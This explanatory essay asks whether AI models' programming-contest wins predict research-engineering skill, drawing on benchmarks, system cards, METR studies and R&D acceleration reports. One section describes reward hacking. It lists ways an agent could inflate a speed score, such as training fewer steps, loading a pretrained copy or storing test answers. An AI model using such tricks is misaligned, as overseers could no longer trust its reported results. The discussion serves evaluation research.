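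Setting up a problem can take a lot of work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve for mathematics, found that experts spent many months discovering the constraints and rewards that would lead the system to valid solutions. They often learned what they should have asked for only by looking at early results. Mathematical problems may be harder to set up than kernels, where a correct slow version already exists. But the finding suggests that even when the search is fast, people can still spend a long time working out exactly what to search for.

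### People and models on the same task

None of the AlphaEvolve results compares the system with an engineer who had the same task and a fixed amount of time. METR's RE-Bench, published in November 2024, made this comparison on seven research-engineering tasks, including speeding up a kernel and shortening the running time of a fine-tuning script without changing its behaviour. METR wrote a starting program, a scorer and a strong reference solution for each task, and scaled the results so that the starting program scored 0 and the reference solution scored 1. The 61 experts made 71 eight-hour attempts.

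The winner depended on the time allowed. With two hours per task, the best AI agents scored about four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were narrowly ahead. With 32 hours, split across several attempts with only the best counted, the experts scored twice as high as the agents. The agents could write and test programs far faster than people, which helped most when time was short, whereas the experts gained more from additional time. The agents used 2024 models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview, so the amount of time people need to pull ahead has probably changed a good deal since.

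RE-Bench's tasks are closer to research engineering than AtCoder's, since they involve real training code and chips. But METR still chose the tasks and decided what counted as a good solution. Nobody had to persuade a colleague that a kernel was worth speeding up, or keep the new version working for a year.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a more recent comparison. Each time Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model code that trains a small AI model and tells it to make the code run as fast as possible. The model rewrites the code, runs it, times it and repeats. The new version must pass the same correctness checks as the original.

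In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. Anthropic estimates that a skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

Anthropic warns against reading the figure of 52 as a speed-up of real training. It depends heavily on how much room for improvement the original code leaves, and experts have presumably spent years working on a company's main training code. The comparison between models is more informative because the task stayed the same.

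The comparison with people is weaker. Anthropic calls Claude superhuman at this kind of optimization, but it doesn't say how far the researcher would get in a week, or how much time and computation Claude used. The RE-Bench results suggest that both matter. Even so, a person who needs most of a day to reach a 4-fold speedup would have to make much faster progress afterwards to reach 52-fold.

Anthropic also designed the test, trained the models and reported the scores. It runs the same test at every release, so Sutskever's worry about training for benchmarks applies. Outsiders can't rule out such training, although the large gains on AtCoder's new problems make it less likely that the models improved only on one familiar task.

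### When the score rises and the work gets worse

An automatic scorer can reward a program that doesn't do the intended job, a problem researchers call reward hacking. An agent that has to make a training script faster could train the model for fewer steps, skip the longest documents or load an already trained copy. A kernel could store the answers to the test inputs and look them up. A scorer that measured only time would rate all of these as excellent.

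Correctness checks catch the tricks that their author thought of. Other faults may be harder to anticipate, and they needn't look like cheating. For example, a faster script might round its numbers more coarsely. This could pass every check on a small model but make the loss diverge in the fifth week of training a model the size of OPT-175B.

A search through many programs makes this problem worse. Suppose one candidate in a thousand exploits a flaw in the scorer and gets a higher score than any honest solution. An engineer who tries ten programs has about a 1% chance of coming across such a candidate. For a system that tries 5,000, the chance is

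1 − 0.999^5000 ≈ 99%

and because the system keeps whatever scores highest, it will choose the faulty program. Many attempts help a system find a rare correct program, but they help it just as much to find a rare flaw in the scorer. A scorer that was good enough for comparing the work of a few people may therefore be too weak for an automated search.

AtCoder's fresh inputs would catch a program that had stored its answers, but they wouldn't correct a scoring formula that rewarded the wrong thing. This hardly matters in a contest, because the formula defines who wins. An engineer's formula is only a proxy for the actual goal, such as a cheaper training run that produces an equally good model.

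Engineers can also read the winning program before using it, but a thorough search may find one that is hard to follow. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, described one of AlphaEvolve's circuit designs as "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that Google built it into its next TPUs. A surprising design might be a real improvement or might only exploit a flaw in the scoring, and engineers have to find out which before the chips go into production.

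### How much of the job has a score

Neither Anthropic nor Google DeepMind estimates what share of its engineering work has a reliable score. Performance optimization has one, but most of the other duties in Anthropic's job advertisements don't, so the share is probably well below 100%.

The overall effect depends heavily on the share of a team's time that goes to scored work. If AI systems did all of that work instantly and nobody had to check it, a team that had spent a fifth of its time on it would get 1.25 times as much done as before. With a share of half, the team would get twice as much done, and with 90%, ten times as much. So a 52-fold result on one kind of task is compatible with almost any effect on a whole research team's output.

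Some debugging also has a natural score. In one of Anthropic's examples, a routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude tried one setting at a time until it found the debugging option responsible, then reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, compared with an estimated two to three days for a person. Whether a job crashes is almost as clear a result as a contest judge's verdict. There is no such clear test for a mistake in packing documents, which changes the loss only slightly.

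People can also enlarge the share by writing scorers for work that lacks them. Anthropic did this with an open research question, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise the training of a stronger one. It defined a floor, the performance of the weak supervisor by itself, and a ceiling, the performance of the strong model when trained on correct answers. The score was the fraction of the gap that a method closed:

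score = (result − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

If the floor were 60% accuracy and the ceiling 80%, a method that reached 75% would score 0.75, because it closed three-quarters of the gap. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. A group of Claude agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computation. The agents designed all the experiments themselves.

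The agents' method didn't transfer cleanly to Anthropic's production-scale models. The score measured success in a small experiment, but Anthropic wanted a method that would work on large models. A better scorer would have had to test candidates on large models, where each test takes far more compute, so the agents could have run fewer of them.

AI systems might come to write the scorers too. To do this well, they would have to judge what a project needs and notice when a good score no longer reflects those needs. Anthropic says Claude still has large gaps in its judgement when choosing goals, in both engineering and research.

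## Do models that win contests also do well at research engineering?

Comparing the two kinds of work can only suggest whether a system that is good at one will be good at the other, but some models have scores on both. OpenAI credits GPT-5, for example, with solving 11 of the 12 ICPC problems. At the model's release, OpenAI reported that it scored 74.9% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 69.1% for o3.

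GPT-5 did well on contest problems and on tests of small repairs to existing code, although METR's reviewers would have rejected about half of the changes that pass such tests. Repairing a Python library is still quite different from research engineering, which OpenAI tests separately.

### OpenAI's models on OpenAI's own problems

OpenAI tests its models on research engineering work to learn if and when they could do the job of one of its research engineers. It publishes the results in a system card, a safety document released with the model. The December 2025 card for GPT-5.2 describes four such tests and compares the model with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a slightly older version for long coding jobs.

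| Test | What the model has to do | What counts as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI PRs | Make a change that an OpenAI employee once made to the company's code | All the hidden tests pass | GPT-5.2 did best of OpenAI's models |
| MLE-bench | Build and train models for contests on Kaggle, a data-science website | A score worth at least a bronze medal | GPT-5.2 about level with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max |
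| PaperBench | Reproduce AI research papers from scratch | A share of many small graded tasks | GPT-5.2 one point behind GPT-5.1-Codex-Max |
| OpenAI-Proof Q&A | Explain what caused real problems in OpenAI's projects | The right diagnosis on one attempt | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max did best, with 8% |

The first test resembles a contest in some ways. The agent gets the code from before the change and a description of what to do, and hidden tests grade the result. OpenAI's staff wrote the descriptions, so someone has already decided what needs changing.

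MLE-bench consists of 75 Kaggle competitions that offered a total of $1.9 million in prizes. OpenAI reports results on 30 of the smaller ones. In one competition, the agent has to identify chemicals from rotated pictures of their molecules. For each competition, the agent gets a graphics processor, the data and usually 24 hours. The work is similar to AtCoder's heuristic division, but the agent has to train a model to test an idea, so each trial takes much longer.

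PaperBench uses 20 papers from ICML 2024, a leading machine-learning conference, and divides the work of reproducing them into 8,316 separately graded tasks, or more than 400 per paper. OpenAI used ten of the papers in its tests. An agent has to write all the code and run the experiments, but it knows from the paper what result to expect, which an engineer running a new experiment does not.

The last test is the least like a contest. OpenAI collected 20 problems that had each delayed a major project by at least a day. Some of these problems had affected large training runs or launches. They include strange measurements during training, unexplained losses of performance and subtle bugs. The model gets the code and the run records, and has to work out what went wrong. Meta's engineers faced much the same job when OPT-175B's loss began to climb.

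The best score of 8% is equivalent to explaining 1.6 of 20 of OpenAI's worst bugs. Two successors to GPT-5 scored no higher than this. GPT-5 itself, which solved about 92% of the ICPC's problems, can't have done better either if OpenAI tested it, because the company writes that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max "remains" the highest-scoring model.

That comparison exaggerates the difference between contests and engineering. OpenAI chose each problem for its test because it had taken a team more than a day. The ICPC sets problems for students to solve in an afternoon, and nearly every team solved the easiest one. If OpenAI's engineers fix most bugs within an hour or two, the test leaves out nearly all of their debugging, and a model might be good at fixing those quicker bugs. Still, the bugs that hold up a training run for days are presumably among the most expensive.

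The conditions also differed. In Baku, a second model chose among GPT-5's programs, while on OpenAI-Proof Q&A a model gets one attempt. More attempts might well raise the 8%, as they do in contests, but nobody would tell the model which diagnosis was right. An engineer would have to test them, perhaps by restarting the training run.

Three months after the perfect score at the ICPC, OpenAI concluded that GPT-5.2 had not reached the company's "High" level for AI self-improvement, which it defines as equivalent to a "performant mid-career research engineer".

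Tracking the scores through 2026 is difficult because the tests have changed. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI kept MLE-bench but also listed Monorepo-Bench and an internal evaluation of research debugging. Scores for older models can change too. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that its figures for earlier models may come from later versions of those models than the ones OpenAI tested at launch, so a trend drawn from several cards could be misleading.

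OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (9 July 2026) reports that none of the three GPT-5.6 models reached the High level for self-improvement. That same month, OpenAI won at AtCoder with a model that one of its researchers called comparable to GPT-5.6. If OpenAI still defined High as it had in December, a model of about this strength could win the hardest programming contests without matching a good mid-career research engineer.

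I would be cautious about the second half of that sentence if OpenAI were the only judge, and it is.

The company has some reason to be slow to declare that a model has reached High, because models at that level need extra safeguards. The AtCoder system's harness also let it use more test-time compute than an ordinary user of GPT-5.6 would.

### Do the two skills rise together?

A comparison that includes other companies' models as well as OpenAI's might show that contest skill and engineering skill usually go together. METR has looked at this using time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time.

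METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated horizons for nine existing benchmarks and compared them with those on METR's own software and research tasks. The contest problems came from LiveCodeBench, which draws mostly on AtCoder and on LeetCode, a website where programmers practise for job interviews. METR assumed that success falls with the length of the task according to

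odds of success = exp( β × log₂( h / t ) )

where h is the model's horizon, t is the time the task takes a person, and β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the odds are even. On METR's own tasks β is about 0.6, so a model succeeds on about 35% of tasks twice as long as its horizon and 23% of those four times as long.

In mid-2025, the best models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes or more on contest programming, contest mathematics, science questions and METR's software tasks, and these horizons were doubling every two to six months. Horizons for operating a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar rate. Contest programming and software engineering therefore looked much more similar to each other than to computer use.

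The contest estimate is rough, however, because nobody timed people on the LiveCodeBench problems. METR's Thomas Kwa instead used his own typical times from interview practice, which were 8 minutes for an easy LeetCode problem, 20 for a medium one and 40 for a hard one. Problems at the ICPC or the IOI are far harder than most of these.

Success also fell much faster with difficulty on LiveCodeBench than on METR's own tasks. METR calculates that the slopes would match if hard problems took about 40 times as long as easy ones, but in Kwa's data they take only five times as long. If Kwa's times are right, the slope, β, is about 1.4, and a model would solve about 94% of contest problems a quarter as long as its horizon, compared with 77% for METR's tasks. A model with the same horizon on both is therefore more likely to fail at a short engineering task than at a short contest problem.

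METR's trend lines also follow whichever model was best in each domain at the time. The two horizons could therefore rise together even if one company's model led in contests and another's in engineering. METR suggests they might rise together because benchmark tasks, unlike much real work, are nearly always cheap to run and score, so developers can easily use reinforcement learning to improve their models' performance on them. On its more recent page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude.

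Models that are good at mathematics tend to be good at coding too. Epoch AI compared models' scores on 15 benchmarks, using pairs of benchmarks that had at least five models in common. The median rank correlation was 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories.

Epoch AI warns that some of this correlation comes from comparing models of different ages. A model from 2026 beats one from 2023 at nearly everything, whatever the connection between the skills. Suppose that scores on a contest benchmark and an engineering benchmark both rise by 10 points a year. Suppose also that models released on the same day differ by about 6 points on each (the standard deviation), and that doing well on one has nothing to do with doing well on the other. Among models released evenly over three years, the shared trend contributes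 a variance of 10² × 3²/12 = 75, and the unrelated differences contribute 6² = 36. The correlation is then

75 / (75 + 36) ≈ 0.68

which happens to be Epoch AI's figure, although there is no correlation at all among models of the same age. (Epoch AI compared ranks rather than scores, but that makes little difference here.) The real correlation among contemporaries is probably above zero. It could easily be well below 0.68.

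Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looks for what is left in benchmark scores once general ability is removed. It uses principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that captures as much of the variation among models as possible, then a second sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures as much of the rest as possible. The first sum accounts for about half of the variation, and every benchmark has a positive weight in it, including SWE-bench Verified and the hardest mathematics benchmarks.

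The second component is only borderline significant. Models that score high on it are relatively good at office tasks, operating a computer and playing the factory-building game Factorio, while models that score low are relatively good at vision and very hard mathematics. Five of Anthropic's Claude models have the highest scores, which is why the component is called "Claudiness". GPT-5, which solved 11 ICPC problems, has the lowest score, making it the least agentic model in the set relative to its general ability.

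That is suggestive, but the component doesn't closely match the difference between contests and engineering. The benchmarks with the largest weights include neither a programming contest nor SWE-bench Verified. Epoch AI also estimated many missing scores from similar models' scores, which may make the pattern look clearer than it is.

Later data separate software engineering from mathematics more directly. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) finds that most generations of Claude do better on software benchmarks than their general score would predict, and worse on mathematics. The shortfall in mathematics may be shrinking, since it is less than one point for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7.

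Epoch AI gives two possible explanations for a single general component. Models might have one underlying ability, so that improving it improves everything. Or they might have many separate abilities that developers pay to improve at the same time because customers want them all. Epoch AI takes the Claude pattern as a little evidence for the second explanation, since Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding and this didn't make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

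If one underlying ability drives both contest and engineering performance, a contest medal is direct evidence about engineering. If developers have to work on each ability separately, the medal mostly shows that a company developed contest skill, and a forecaster still needs to find out whether it developed engineering skill too.

### Models that are good at one and not the other

This is easier to see in small models, because their developers can't make them good at everything. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* describes an NVIDIA model that uses 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters at a time. With a lot of test-time compute, the model scored 439.28 on the IOI 2025 tasks, about one point above the gold threshold, and solved 10 of the 12 ICPC problems. NVIDIA compares it with three other models from about the same time. Terminal-Bench, in the last column, consists of difficult tasks that an agent does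 by typing commands.

| Model | LiveCodeBench v6 | IOI 2025 | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-Cascade 2 | 87.2% | 439.28 | 50.2% | 21.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 78.7% | – | 60.5% | 31.0% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 74.6% | 348.6 | 69.2% | 40.5% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 68.3% | – | 38.8% | 8.5% |

The first three models rank in the opposite order on the two software tests. Qwen3.5 is about the same size as Nemotron-Cascade 2 and falls 90 points short of a gold medal, but it scores 19 percentage points higher than Nemotron-Cascade 2 on SWE-bench Verified and nearly twice as high on Terminal-Bench. Across all four models, the rank correlation between LiveCodeBench and either software test is only 0.2.

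Four models are far too few for a reliable correlation, and NVIDIA chose them for its own purposes. It also took some of the scores from other developers, whose harnesses may have differed. But a 19-point gap is hard to explain by harnesses alone, and because the models are of similar age, a shared trend over time isn't inflating the correlation. At least at this size, a model can earn a gold-medal score at the IOI and still be ordinary at software engineering.

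NVIDIA's explanation is that the model needs stronger pretraining on knowledge and more reinforcement learning on agentic tasks. This fits Epoch AI's second picture, in which developers have to work on each ability separately.

NVIDIA built Nemotron-3-Nano and Nemotron-Cascade 2, compared in the last row of the table, from the same pretrained model, so all of the difference between them comes from later training. Nemotron-Cascade 2 does far better in contests, and it also scores 11 points higher on SWE-bench Verified and 13 points higher on Terminal-Bench. These gains don't show that contest training helps with software engineering, because NVIDIA also trained the model on examples of software-engineering and terminal agents and used reinforcement learning to teach it to repair software. Those stages could explain the whole gain. On a test of calling external tools, where contest training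 might also have helped, Nemotron-Cascade 2 scored slightly lower than Nemotron-3-Nano, at 52.9 compared with 53.8.

NVIDIA's later contest model, which scored 468 points on the IOI 2025 tasks with GenCorrect, also started from Nemotron-3-Nano. That starting model solved 38.8% of SWE-bench Verified and 8.5% of Terminal-Bench, and one programme of contest training took it past the gold threshold. Ficek and colleagues tested the trained model on contests and warn that their findings may not generalize beyond competitive programming.

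The Chinese company DeepSeek reported gold-medal results at both the IOI and the ICPC in 2025 for its specialised model, DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. To generate worked mathematics solutions for training Nemotron-Cascade 2, NVIDIA used Speciale for those that involved only reasoning and the ordinary DeepSeek-V3.2 for those that used a programming tool. This is weak evidence that Speciale is the worse agent of the two, because NVIDIA may have had practical reasons for the choice.

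### Does training on one improve the other?

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of contest training. To isolate it, researchers could train one copy of a model only on contest problems, give another copy no further training, and test both on repository work. In a second experiment, they could train on repository work and test on contests.

Ficek and colleagues carried out the training half of the first experiment. They removed the test problems from the training data and found that contest skill carried over very well to new contests, although other contests are the easiest tasks for it to transfer to. With one attempt per problem, their small model improved from 16.9% to 51.0% on the ICPC 2025 problems and from 17.6% to 71.6% on LiveCodeBench Pro.

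The training method may also matter, because NVIDIA's small model learned mostly by imitation. Huan and colleagues (2026) found that reinforcement learning on mathematics carried over to other subjects better than imitation on the same problems did. If the same holds for programming, NVIDIA's model is a poor guide to how much OpenAI's models gain from training on contest problems, since OpenAI relies much more on reinforcement learning.

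Large general models provide little evidence on this question, because their developers train them on contest problems together with many other tasks. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes contest problems as one of several kinds of training task, meant to teach algorithmic reasoning. The model reliably solved about 10% of them when training began and about 70% by the end. Some of that gain may have come from training on the other tasks, and contest training may also have improved the model's results on those tasks. Separating these effects would require retraining the model without some of the tasks.

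The best experiments on transfer start from agentic tasks rather than contest problems. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) trained Kimi K2.7 Code, a large open programming model, with reinforcement learning on 1,700 tasks written by experts. The model had to change an existing repository in 1,000 of these tasks and produce something by typing commands in the other 700.

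Their reward differs from a contest judge's in two ways. The model gets partial credit for each requirement it meets, so meeting 3 of 12 earns 0.25. But if it breaks anything that worked before, it gets nothing, even if it has met all 12. Partial credit helps on hard tasks. If a model has a 10% chance of completing a task, there is about a 43% chance (0.9⁸) that all eight of its attempts will fail, and an all-or-nothing reward would waste them.

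The model improved on all the outside benchmarks that Mehta and colleagues tried. They treat the following five as independent.

| Benchmark | What it asks for | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | Repairs across several files | 60.1% | 64.8% |
| DeepSWE | New features in existing projects | 31.0% | 43.4% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Hard command-line jobs | 67.4% | 82.0% |
| Terminal-Bench 3 | Longer and harder command-line jobs | 1.4% | 12.1% |
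| SWE-Marathon | Complete systems, including machine-learning engineering | 5.0% | 25.0% |

Of the five benchmarks, SWE-Marathon is the most relevant to research engineering, with tasks that take experts up to 400 hours. It has only 20 tasks, though, and the model went from completing one to completing five. Each figure comes from a single run, and other organisations measured two of the starting scores. The authors work for Surge AI, which made the training tasks and so benefits if they look effective. Even so, the improvement across the five benchmarks combined is much too large to be luck, and it holds on the three released after Surge AI had collected its data.

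None of the five is a contest, so this isn't the second experiment either, but it still helps show what a good contest programmer might be missing. Before the training, Kimi usually came close, passing 86% of the tests for the new feature in its median failed run on DeepSWE. Mehta and colleagues read pairs of runs on tasks that the model had newly learned to solve and found four patterns in the earlier failures. The model had forgotten a requirement, tested only the cases its program already handled, broken something that used to work, or checked its result against an assumption it had never verified. They conclude that the model already had most of the knowledge it needed, and that the training taught it a way of finishing work.

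Contest training probably teaches some of this. o3 often writes a slow, obviously correct program to check a fast one, which gives it the kind of reliable answer to test against that Kimi lacked in the fourth pattern. Contestants who test only the easy cases also lose points quickly. But they start from an empty file, so they have no existing code to break, and the problem statement is short, so they are less likely to lose track of a requirement.

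An earlier experiment by the same group suggests that habits of this sort don't depend on programming. In *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering* (2026), the training set had 363 office tasks, such as editing spreadsheets, arranging calendars and finding files, often with several services in one task. It included no software engineering, but Mehta and colleagues report that training on it raised the score on SWE-Bench Pro from 20.5% to 26.3%.

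Practice at keeping track of a long job can make a model better at software engineering, even when the job has nothing to do with code. Contests give a model little of this practice. But a company with a strong contest model may not need much more data to make it a better engineer, because Surge AI's training sets were much smaller than the 1.2 million solutions NVIDIA used to teach its small model to win contests. It is hard to say how much such a model would improve, because Kimi was already a capable software agent before it trained on the 1,700 tasks, and it had come close to succeeding in most of its failures.

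## Has AI research engineering caught up since the medals?

AI agents do much more engineering than they did when OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced their medals. METR's tests measured the early part of this change well, but by the spring of 2026 the best models were too capable for those tests to measure well. Most of the evidence since then comes from Anthropic and OpenAI, which sell the agents and choose what to publish about them.

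### METR's test runs out of hard tasks

To estimate a model's time horizon, METR pays skilled people to attempt most of its tasks, runs an agent six times on each, and finds the task length at which the agent's chance of success falls to 50%.

An agent with a two-hour horizon can have very different chances of success on different two-hour tasks. METR put GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours and 17 minutes and found that, of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

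| Model | Added to METR's chart | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | May 2026 | At least 16 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

The first two estimates come from a revised test that METR (2026) introduced in January. The third comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* by METR's Ajeya Cotra (2026), who says she doesn't take the specific number literally. Opus 4.6's interval overlaps GPT-5's, but both models faced much the same tasks, so it is safer to say that Opus 4.6 is ahead than to say by how much.

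The choice of tasks also matters. The January revision raised GPT-5's horizon from 138 to 214 minutes, although the model was the same. It shortened the estimated doubling time since 2024 from 109 days to 89. (METR corrected a separate calculation error in March, so the January figures are no longer exact.)

A horizon is only reliable if the test includes enough tasks that the model fails. METR's revised test had 228 tasks, but only 31 would take a person eight hours or more. METR had times from people who completed five of those 31, and relied on estimates for the rest. With so few long tasks, a few results can change the horizon a lot. If METR used only those 31 tasks, a model that solved 19 instead of 16 would have a horizon more than 50% longer, given how quickly success usually falls with length on METR's tasks.

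When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Any longer horizon would have depended heavily on which few tasks METR happened to include. The lack of a clear upward trend after that is therefore not evidence that progress slowed.

METR's curve assumes that each doubling of a task's length makes it harder by the same amount. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, William Fithian (2026) dropped this assumption for 26 models and found that, between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were barely harder. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Models made the easier increase before the medals, starting from GPT-4's horizon of about 3.5 minutes. The growth since GPT-5 has been in the harder range, which makes it more impressive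 than it looks on METR's chart.

### Tasks that need judgement

METR published a harder set of tests on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The new tests include more open-ended tasks and tasks that METR expects to take people far longer than those in the original set. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that some capabilities are still growing exponentially.

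Models did much worse when they had to use judgement. METR asked them to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff found none of them useful. Models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. The evaluation task matters more here because writing evaluations is part of a research engineer's job.

Kirgis and colleagues (2026) found something similar in the two case studies in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions of unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. Repeating one of the studies with GPT-5.6 Sol produced much the same outcome.

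Two papers are a very small sample, and authors may be hard to please when somebody else answers their question. The rejections are also better evidence about research than about engineering, since the agents could build and run what they had planned. But engineers also help design experiments, and a bad design can make good code worthless.

### Developers with and without AI

Tests of agents working alone don't measure how much they help an engineer. METR studied this in a randomised trial in the first half of 2025, before the medals. Sixteen experienced developers worked on 246 tasks in large open-source projects they had contributed to for years. For each task, METR decided at random whether the developer could use AI tools. When AI was allowed, most developers used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

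The tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers had expected to be 24% faster, and afterwards they still thought AI had made them 20% faster.

*METR's Time Horizon Metric Reveals AI's Exponential Task Gains*, an anonymous summary of METR's work, lists this slowdown beside the exponential growth in time horizons. The two findings can both be true, because METR times its tasks with people who are new to the code, like a freelancer or a recent hire, while the developers in the trial knew their projects very well. On METR's own code, outsiders needed 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers. An agent as good as a capable outsider could still slow down a maintainer, who has to explain the task, wait, and correct the result.

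By February, METR (2026) had new data, which it used to estimate that tasks took developers returning from the first trial about 18% less time with AI. A task that would take 100 minutes without AI took about 119 minutes with it in the first trial and about 82 in the second. For newly recruited developers, the estimated saving was only about 4%. Both estimates were uncertain enough to be compatible with no saving.

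The second trial probably underestimated the benefit because it missed many of the cases where AI would have helped most. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and others held back the tasks they most wanted to use it for. METR thought developers were probably getting a larger speed-up than a year earlier, but could not say how large.

### Karpathy's nanochat

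Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, has described the same change in his own work. In October 2025 he released nanochat, a compact program that trains a small ChatGPT-like model from start to finish. He wrote nearly all of it by hand, with some help from autocomplete. He had tried coding agents a few times and found that they took more effort than they saved.

In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel that month, Karpathy said the agents kept treating his code as if it worked in the usual way. For example, he had written his own code to synchronize several GPUs, and the agents kept trying to use the standard version. They also added a lot of defensive code that he didn't want. He found agents more useful for routine code, which is common on the internet.

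Weeks after OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems in Baku, AI agents failed at part of building nanochat, a small research engineering project. They could not work out why someone else's code was unusual, a skill that no programming contest tests.

Karpathy changed his mind quickly. In January 2026 he wrote that he had gone from about 80% manual coding in November to about 80% agent coding in December. In March he left an agent running for roughly two days to tune nanochat's training. It found about 20 improvements, which together cut the time needed to train a model as good as GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, by about 11%.

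Karpathy's account is useful because the project stayed the same while the agents improved. But the jobs were different, since tuning could be scored automatically by the model's loss and the original design of nanochat couldn't. Developers in METR's first trial misjudged the effect of AI on their speed by nearly 40 percentage points, so a programmer's sense of working faster isn't strong evidence. Karpathy's March result is better evidence than his January one because he could time the training.

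### Anthropic's figures, and METR's visit

In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged in May, up from low single-digit percentages before February 2025. The figure excludes code Anthropic discarded before merging, but it doesn't show who decided what to write or how much people had to correct.

It also doesn't show how much faster research went. A post by METR's Thomas Kwa and the discussion around it address how much writing more code speeds up progress. If engineers used to spend half their time on other work that each piece of code still requires, instant coding could at most double their output. If a company's code output rises by more than that, some of the extra code probably matters less. Engineers may be testing many more ideas without finding good ones any more often. Kwa says this is his own view and that others at METR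 disagree.

In September, Anthropic published a second measure, the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads", which rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Humans still supervise the work that Claude leads. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so the figure would be inflated if Claude tends to overrate itself. Anthropic had also found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress, as one might expect if AI led a quarter of the work but people were still slowing down the rest.

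METR reached a different conclusion two months later. Four of its researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). They had access to results from unreleased models and held about 15 interviews with staff. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

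The estimate relies partly on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had given a figure of 1.7 when it released its Haiku 5.5 model. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure of 1.9 was higher because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released. The newsletter writer thezvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at the public models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace.

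METR attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, though with great uncertainty. It was more confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that faster growth in spending and other inputs could explain much of the acceleration. The two findings may both be right, since training compute is only one of several inputs, but together they leave AI's share quite uncertain.

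Anthropic's staff gave much higher estimates. In informal Slack polls, users of the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample and the framing of its questions. Even if the 12-fold estimate is accurate, the overall pace would only double if the speedup applied to about 55% of the necessary work.

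METR also heard that AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting people, with few fully autonomous contributions so far. That is more consistent with the second developer trial than with AI replacing an engineer.

Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that publishing what drives the speed-up would give others "a roadmap" for going faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR depends on Anthropic's cooperation for such access, and Mother Jones reports that critics question how well METR can act as a check on the company. But METR was free to state its conclusions, including unwelcome ones. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR called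 it plausible that the models Anthropic had in July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

The doubling is also hard to use as evidence about engineering because the index consists of benchmarks that are easy to score. Part of the acceleration may be in the same kind of skill that contests measure.

### OpenAI's record of real tasks

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) announced that the company had built an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and decided which results to pursue. More than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully had needed human intervention.

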